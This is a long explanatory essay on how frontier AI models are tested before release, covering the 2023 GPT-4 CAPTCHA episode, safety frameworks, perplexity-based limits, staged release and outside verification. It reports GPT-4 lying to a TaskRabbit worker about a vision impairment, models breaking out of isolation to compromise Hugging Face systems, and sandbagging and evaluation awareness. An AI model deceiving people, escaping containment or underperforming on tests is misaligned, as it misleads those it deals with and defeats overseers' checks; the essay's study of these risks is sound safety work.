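# Evaluating frontier AI models before high-stakes use: capabilities, deployment limits, misuse, monitoring and audit

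## What a demonstration shows and what a release decision needs

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to learn, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it could act on its own in ways nobody intended. The tests matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. Public discussion tends to focus on capability demonstrations, in which a model completes a task and so proves that it can do it under those conditions. A company needs to know much more than that to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what protections. The best-known demonstration dates from early 2023 and involves a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

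### The CAPTCHA test of 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals access to the model. ARC Evals was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and is now the organisation METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own, which would mean getting money, renting servers and setting up new copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* summarises one episode in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. Vice wrote that the model had tricked a human to get what it wanted, but added that some details of the experiment were unclear.

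ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later gave the details. The opening prompt told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with 2Captcha (a service that solves them for a fee), and that its task was to hire a human to open one. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what each page displayed. When the 2Captcha login page displayed a puzzle, the model proposed handing it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

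The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle when he asked whether he was dealing with a robot. No researcher wrote the excuse about eyesight. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) re-examines the episode and describes heavy human scaffolding, but it also attributes the lie to the model. After the lie, the worker sent GPT-4 one more answer, but the CAPTCHA had already timed out, and the researcher did not want to press him further. OpenAI's summary ends with the worker providing the results and does not mention that the model never logged in.

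ARC Evals had a sensible reason for all this help. It wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, so it let people step in when the model got stuck on something that seemed trivial. That makes the episode decent evidence that GPT-4 could deal with a stranger and invent a plausible excuse, and poor evidence of what it could do alone. On the larger question, ARC Evals found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. But those were early versions, and the team could not fine-tune them, that is, train them further for the task. The version OpenAI released had a longer context and solved problems better. OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would have to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. It released GPT-4 anyway, and described the release as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning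 from deployment. (The obstacle has since more or less gone: a person with no technical skill can now beat Google's reCAPTCHA by giving plain instructions to an ordinary AI assistant, as *Robot Visions* (2026) demonstrated.)

### From training to use

OpenAI made that decision before any company had published rules for making it. The first set of rules, usually called a safety framework, appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back. Safeguards include refusal training, filters, monitors and account checks. The frameworks vary in what they cover. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and commitments on elicitation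 in only seven. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the strongest performance a model can give, and a developer that tests half-heartedly may never find that its model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI, for example, decides for itself during training whether to continue. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before deployment, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, because of its cybersecurity skills. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these documents would grow into safety cases, which are structured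 arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that a risky training run might one day need approval from an external auditor or regulator.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model in its own research and operations, often before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, as the main protection during research, and alignment testing and close monitoring as the main protection during internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused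 access and built new evaluations and monitoring. In July 2026, other OpenAI models being tested internally with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal deployment involves less documentation than public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers internal deployment only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model evades oversight.

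An evaluation is a single test or measurement, while an assessment is the broader judgement of whether the evidence (tests, documents, interviews) supports a safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds of assessment. The least demanding compares a new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe. A more demanding kind tests for a specific skill without which an attacker would fail, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In the most direct kind, people attempt part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff record their findings in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which leadership approves or rejects with oversight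 from a board committee. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Outside testers can contribute a report, but they don't make the decision.

A developer can begin with a limited release, to few users or with few tools, and widen it as evidence comes in. Shevlane and colleagues thought safe deployment would often work this way. The developer adjusts the deployment boundary, which defines who may use the system, for which tasks, with which tools, permissions and data, and under what oversight. The natural document for this decision is a deployment risk assessment, which sets out whether the model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs.

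When developers release a model generally, they publish a system card describing their tests, the results and their safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. But when a system card is published with the model, outside readers see it only after the company has decided to release. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers share their risk assessments earlier, while comment and criticism could still affect the decision.

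When a hospital, a utility or a ministry adopts the model, the decision passes to that institution, and the developer's documents are poorly suited to its needs. Shevlane and colleagues separate the risk of a domain from the risk of a model and deal only with the model. They also set aside the harm a model causes by doing an important job badly, for which ordinary accuracy tests are more useful. A hospital cares a great deal about that harm, and it can't infer how often the model misreads a patient's notes from a finding that the model falls short of a bioweapons threshold. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI urged testing in context and asked businesses building on the model to document its abilities and limits for their own users. The institution therefore has to assess its own version of the system, with its own data and staff, and decide what the model may touch.

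### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers run two kinds of test, and the standard source for the distinction is "Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws. Alignment evaluations measure its propensity to do so, such as whether it pursues goals nobody gave it, resists shutdown, or gives in to a malicious user. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Deploying such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about how it behaves.

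The CAPTCHA episode is mostly evidence of capability. It is also weak evidence of propensity, because the model came up with the excuse itself, but in a single run where researchers had set the goal and supplied the false name it used. One transcript can't establish how often GPT-4 would deceive people in ordinary use.

Propensity is harder to test than capability. A single success proves a capability, but a claim of good behaviour has to hold across all the settings in which people will use the model. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down. That statement is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test. Researchers now call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they call deliberate underperformance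 on a test sandbagging. If a developer trains a model to pass a known evaluation, a pass no longer indicates low risk. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and they conclude that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

### When models became agents

GPT-4 produced only text, so ARC Evals enabled it to act by wrapping it in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. The software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, retries) is called its harness, and a model with a harness that lets it take actions is called an agent. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

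Another of OpenAI's testers gave GPT-4 a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find alternatives that could be bought. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew the tester was an academic or had made a mistake. A chemistry quiz would have shown none of this, and the outcome depended partly on the supplier's checks, which no test of the model covers.

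By the end of 2023 the testers had stopped rescuing agents that got stuck, and intervened only to get past refusals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) show why the change mattered, since anyone who saw only GPT-4o's coding interview score would have badly overrated it as an agent. The model scored 95% on the company's coding interview for researchers, with a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. On the replication tasks it scored 0% across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps, and it failed all ten trials on a set of machine learning tasks from METR.

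That gap reflected the models of 2024. GPT-4 had needed a researcher to click its links. By September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

### What a demonstration leaves open

A successful demonstration shows that a model can do at least that much, but not how much more it could do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the most it can do when used by people who may try harder than the developer's own testers did.

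OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4's information about weapons was most likely to be useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training. They also compared the model with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened research by several hours in some cases. This comparison comes close to measuring uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over the tools they already have. But saving research time does not necessarily raise the chance of success. A misuse pathway, the sequence of steps from access to harm, also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get, and the testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to attempt it.

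Safeguards need separate evidence. The GPT-4 system card includes pairs of answers in which an early version complies with an objectionable request and the launch version refuses. These pairs show that training changed the answers to those prompts, but not that the refusals would withstand a determined attempt to get round them. OpenAI conceded in the same document that its models remained "quite brittle" after safety training. A demonstration also doesn't show whether anyone would notice misuse. In the CAPTCHA test, the worker became suspicious and asked about it, but carried on after getting a false answer. The Frontier Model Forum states that its guide to capability assessments does not cover the effectiveness of new safeguards, alignment, monitoring after deployment or assessment by third parties.

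Auditability is the degree to which qualified outsiders can check a developer's safety claims against records, systems and staff. A report from an outside tester does not guarantee it. A reader of the system card in March 2023 could not have known that a researcher had written one of the model's reasoning steps. This became public because ARC Evals chose to publish it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Embedded assessments go further, because the assessors get employee-like access, usually on the developer's premises. OpenAI announced its first in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examining its alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

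## Four views of what should decide a release

Nearly everyone who writes about release decisions wants capability tests, safeguards, monitoring and some checking by outsiders. They disagree about which of these should decide a release when the evidence conflicts. For example, a model may do badly on dangerous tasks but have safeguards that nobody has tried hard to break, or a developer may be satisfied when an outside assessor isn't. The four main answers are what the model can do, how the whole deployed system behaves, what limited use reveals, and what independent assessors confirm. Few people hold only one of these views. OpenAI has argued for both capability limits and learning from use, and Anthropic's leaders have argued for both capability measures and outside verification.

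### Capability thresholds

If a model can't carry out a dangerous task even with further training, good tools and a skilled person drawing out its best work, a malicious user can't get it to do that task either, however weak the filters are. A developer who has established this can set aside most of the hard questions about users and safeguards. The decision rule is to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, test each model against them with the strongest elicitation available, and release it if it stays below all of them. A model that reaches a threshold can't be released until it has safeguards that match that threshold. Most developers' frameworks contain some version of this rule, and Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb rests on the same reasoning.

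The rule also has practical advantages. A developer can start testing during training, before there are any users to study, and can run the same tests on every model for much less than it costs to study a product in use. Companies can also compare scores. If two rivals promise not to release a model above some level, each can in principle check whether the other has complied. A promise of "adequate monitoring" is harder to check because a company's own staff tend to decide what counts as adequate.

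But somebody has to choose the tasks. A bioweapons threshold doesn't help a developer find an ability that no one thought to test, and new models have repeatedly had such abilities.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a way around this problem in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, developers can get warning of new abilities by tracking how well a model predicts, without having to guess what those abilities will be.

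This stage of training is called pretraining. The model works through a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that models began resolving open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural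 logarithms, the usual convention, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today.

He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, a current practice that he expects to work less well as models improve.

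Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They were concerned about more than misuse and misbehaviour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". This argument supports limiting capability even after alignment has been solved. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

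Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay. The criticism is harsh but has some basis, since Pachocki names a range in which he expects new abilities but leaves the limit itself to a future agreement. The Rupture Brief also points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Pachocki had gone further in September, when he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced through auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

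Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit he thinks it has serious drawbacks, the main one being that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. That is the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. Anthropic rates models on a capability index of its own, and the Japanese news site behind oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets some of those ratings beside the loss figures:

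| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses while the index rose from 130 to 140.

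Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. And if developers agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each measures it on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the curves are comparable. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well overall but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is about 23% lower, and it looks much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by characters instead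 of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still be measuring loss on different private code.

All this makes a strong case against a limit set by perplexity alone. But Pachocki also wrote "and other measurements", and Kaplan proposes a mixture of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Perplexity looks useful as a warning sign, since a sharp fall is a good reason to look for new abilities, but it can't establish that a model is safe to release.

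A similar problem affects any rule that counts only one source of ability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in several jurisdictions assumed that ability comes from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length when people use them. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but that now looks wrong. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a loss of 0.876, and OpenAI has since reached about 0.76.

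### The deployed system

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe or unsafe makes sense only after specifying where and how people will use it.

Their best example is phishing. A phishing email can look like an ordinary work email. It might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. The companies that run mail filters and block malicious websites are much better placed to stop the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model.

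Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, came to a compatible conclusion in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They want evaluators to study three things separately: a system's capability, its interaction with users, and its effect on society. For misinformation, an evaluator can measure how often the model gets facts wrong, then whether users believe the errors, and then whether widespread use damages trust in public information. The error rate alone doesn't answer the other two questions, because a fairly accurate model could do more damage than a sloppy one if only the sloppy model's users check its answers. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations looked only at capability.

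On this view, the developer first defines the deployment, including the system and its users. The developer then asks what harm those users could do or suffer with the system beyond what they already could without it, and releases it if the protections in and around the model reduce that added harm to an acceptable level. The same model might pass as a drafting assistant in a law firm but fail as an agent with access to the firm's passwords.

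This rule and the threshold rule can lead to opposite decisions. It may be reasonable to give a model far above a cybersecurity threshold to a small group of vetted defenders, which was roughly Anthropic's reasoning for its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. A model below every threshold may still be unfit for use on a hospital ward.

The engineer O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model compresses text, and it can't predict what an agent will do with an API key, the credential that lets software use an outside service. O'Shei prefers checkpoints that test whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment.

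People who favour thresholds reply, with good reason, that boundaries move. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the contexts in which people will use it. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or downloads them when they are published, takes the model out of its system altogether. The OpenAI models that broke out of their isolation in July 2026 were inside a boundary that the company itself had drawn.

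Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that a containment failure is a failure of OpenAI's system, not of the model. But a careful evaluator would then have to consider the worst system the model might end up in, and for a sufficiently dangerous model that is very close to asking what the model can do. The case for judging the deployed system is strongest for ordinary harms, where context varies widely and one failure is survivable, and weaker for catastrophic harms, where containment has to work every time.

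### Staged release

A developer who relies on thresholds or on an analysis of the deployed system has to find the important facts before release. OpenAI has long doubted that this is possible. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and applying the lessons of each step to the next. OpenAI doesn't assume that it can predict every problem from theory, and holds that it must test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory.

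This view has a lot in its favour. A popular model has far more users than testers, and the users try things that no tester would think of. Attackers adapt to defences, so developers know little about how well a defence works until someone has seriously attacked it. Banks, schools and email providers also have to adapt, and they can prepare much better for abilities they have seen than for ones they have only read about. And if a developer holds everything back until it feels sure, the public eventually has to adjust to several years of progress at once.

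OpenAI first worked this way in 2019 with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over about nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. The more recent episode of limited internal use is better evidence, because it exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed.

Under this approach, tests before release need only show that the first step is safe enough to take. The developer starts with the smallest group of users it can learn from, watches what happens, and widens access if problems stay rare and minor. If they don't, it narrows access or withdraws the model.

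Staged release works only if the early harms are small, visible and reversible. Bad advice from a customer service agent usually meets those conditions. Help with a pathogen doesn't, because even one success may do unacceptable harm, and neither does publishing weights, which no one can recall. Early users are also a poor sample, because someone planning an attack can wait for general release or behave well until then. A month without incidents among vetted partners is therefore little evidence of what will happen once anyone can sign up. Developers also have a financial incentive to widen access and avoid narrowing it, since wider access brings in revenue and restrictions upset paying customers.

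OpenAI itself accepts that learning by release has limits. In *our principles*, it says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure serious alignment, safety or societal problems are sufficiently solved before it goes further.

### Independent verification

Under any of these rules, the developer can still run the tests, set the deployment limits, read the monitoring data and profit from the release. Supporters of outside verification think this conflict of interest matters more than the choice of evidence. They would release a model only after qualified people who are independent of the developer, and who can see what its staff see, have confirmed the claims the release depends on. A proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would grade how much confidence such a check deserves.

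The most detailed recent version of this view is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines federal legislation for frontier AI in the United States. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks that good choices can make the risks of AI very small, but he doesn't trust companies to make those choices unsupervised. His main reason, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), is that a single company that cuts corners can endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

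Under Amodei's outline, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company to judge whether its safety practices were adequate and check that they operated as described.

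The rest of the outline is about the pace of AI development. The law would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. This is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors with no human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

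Anthropic has begun to apply parts of this to itself. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period, postponed the training of its next model from November to January, and started working with embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations will get access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs.

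The weakness of verification is that it settles who judges a model without settling the standard they should use. Even an assessor embedded in the company has to decide whether a score is too high or a filter lets too much through. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks contested judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own activities. To slow the field, though, he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which has the advantage of not requiring anyone to rule on whether a particular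 model is safe.

Other critics ask what happens after an assessor rejects a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic with the supervision of banks. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. The November outline partly answers this objection, since it would make access compulsory and let the government block a model. Until a legislature passes something like it, an embedded evaluator can observe and report but can't block a model.

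### Cost, delay and regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's outline outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the outline "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending the rules that are meant to restrain it in its own favor.

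The charge is worth taking seriously. Resident evaluators, licensed tests and a written assessment for every training run may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which can easily afford them. Any rule that slows every developer benefits the one in the lead, and in September Karpf, who opposes deregulation, described Anthropic as currently winning the race. The leading developers also employ many of the people who know enough to write the tests.

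Delaying a release also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who expects AI to produce such cures has to count the people who will die while a useful model waits for approval. Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. An agency that slow would be certifying models that their developers had already replaced. Some also worry that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones completed the paperwork.

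Amodei's best reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that he rejects two protections a self-interested company would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. The duties he proposes would also fall only on frontier companies, which spares most small ones, though not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

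A rule that binds every developer also reduces how far a cautious one falls behind its rivals. When OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI would have lost less ground if its rivals had had to pause too. On China, Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better security for model weights. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that it is large enough for the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, and wants an international agreement.

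The delays now under discussion are short. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept up the practice. They consider both estimates very uncertain. People who think the danger is real find such delays too short, and the delays seem unlikely to be ruinous for anyone else.

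Sacks's charge is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the testers or setting the pass marks, and to watch how the rules affect new entrants. But it is a weak argument for letting the largest companies continue to assess themselves, because an industry that writes its own rules, applies them and judges its own compliance already has the control it would gain by capturing a regulator.

### Where the views part

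Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a small chance of catastrophe is worth. Much of it depends on questions of fact that researchers can investigate:

- When a model fails a dangerous task, does it lack the ability, or did the testers fail to draw it out? Thresholds can clear a model only if testers can tell the difference.
- Does any general measure, whether loss or a capability index, follow the dangerous abilities closely enough to serve as a common limit?
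- How much does a model add to what an attacker can already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model? If it adds little, a high score on a dangerous task is a weak reason to hold the model back.
- Do safeguards and access limits hold against people who attack them for weeks? If they don't, a deployed system is hardly safer than the model inside it.
- Does monitoring catch misuse and misbehaviour while the developer can still reverse a release, and does it cover the developer's own use of the model?
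- What do outsiders have to see before their approval is worth more than the developer's word?
- When outsiders find something serious, does the developer delay, restrict or change the model? If it doesn't, verification informs the public and decides nothing.

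## Can testing show that a model lacks a capability?

A developer that relies on thresholds has to treat a model's failures as evidence that it lacks a skill. But a model that has the skill may still fail because it had too few attempts, the wrong tools or a badly worded instruction. It may also refuse the task or fail on purpose.

A genuine success leaves no such doubt, because it sets a lower bound on the model's capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network it had built, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a person. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI therefore described it as "at least capable" of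 attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The seven failures hardly weaken that conclusion, because an attacker can usually try again.

To release a model on the grounds that it can't do something, a developer needs an upper bound on the model's capability. The only evidence a test can provide for that bound is the model's failures.

### What a thousand failures prove

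Suppose a tester gives a model the same task 1,000 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a run of failures would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a determined user who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

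If a model fails every attempt at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. No number of failures brings this bound to zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million failures. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would, after 1,000 failures, give even odds of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. That starting point overstates the chance of success, since many tasks are beyond the model's ability.

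Real test programmes are much smaller. METR gives a model six runs at each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Six failures out of six are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39% on that task, though METR bases its conclusions on about 1,000 pooled runs rather than on single tasks. If the 100 failed replication trials of GPT-4o had all been attempts at one task, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

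The 0.3% bound depends on the attempts being independent, and they may not be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails every time, the failures may share a cause. If the harness lacks a tool that the task requires, for example, the tester learns no more from a thousand failures than from one. The bound also applies only to one model in one harness with one budget, while a developer planning a release wants to know what other people will be able to do with their own harnesses.

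### Harnesses and token budgets

A better harness can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. The model exploited 5% of them on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The first score was therefore not an upper limit on what the model could do.

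The token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, has a similar effect. A larger budget lets an agent try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. AISI raised the budget on its cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Results improved by up to 59% and were still rising at the largest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). AISI saw the same pattern in GPT-5.5, whose scores kept rising up to the limits of 50 million tokens on narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. GPT-5.5 failed to solve a range that imitates an industrial control system, but a reader can't tell whether it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens, because its scores were still rising elsewhere.

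Testers sometimes keep the token budget low on purpose. To compare models over time, AISI caps some cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. That is reasonable for a fair comparison, but the same score would mislead someone deciding whether to release a model.

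### Three kinds of claim

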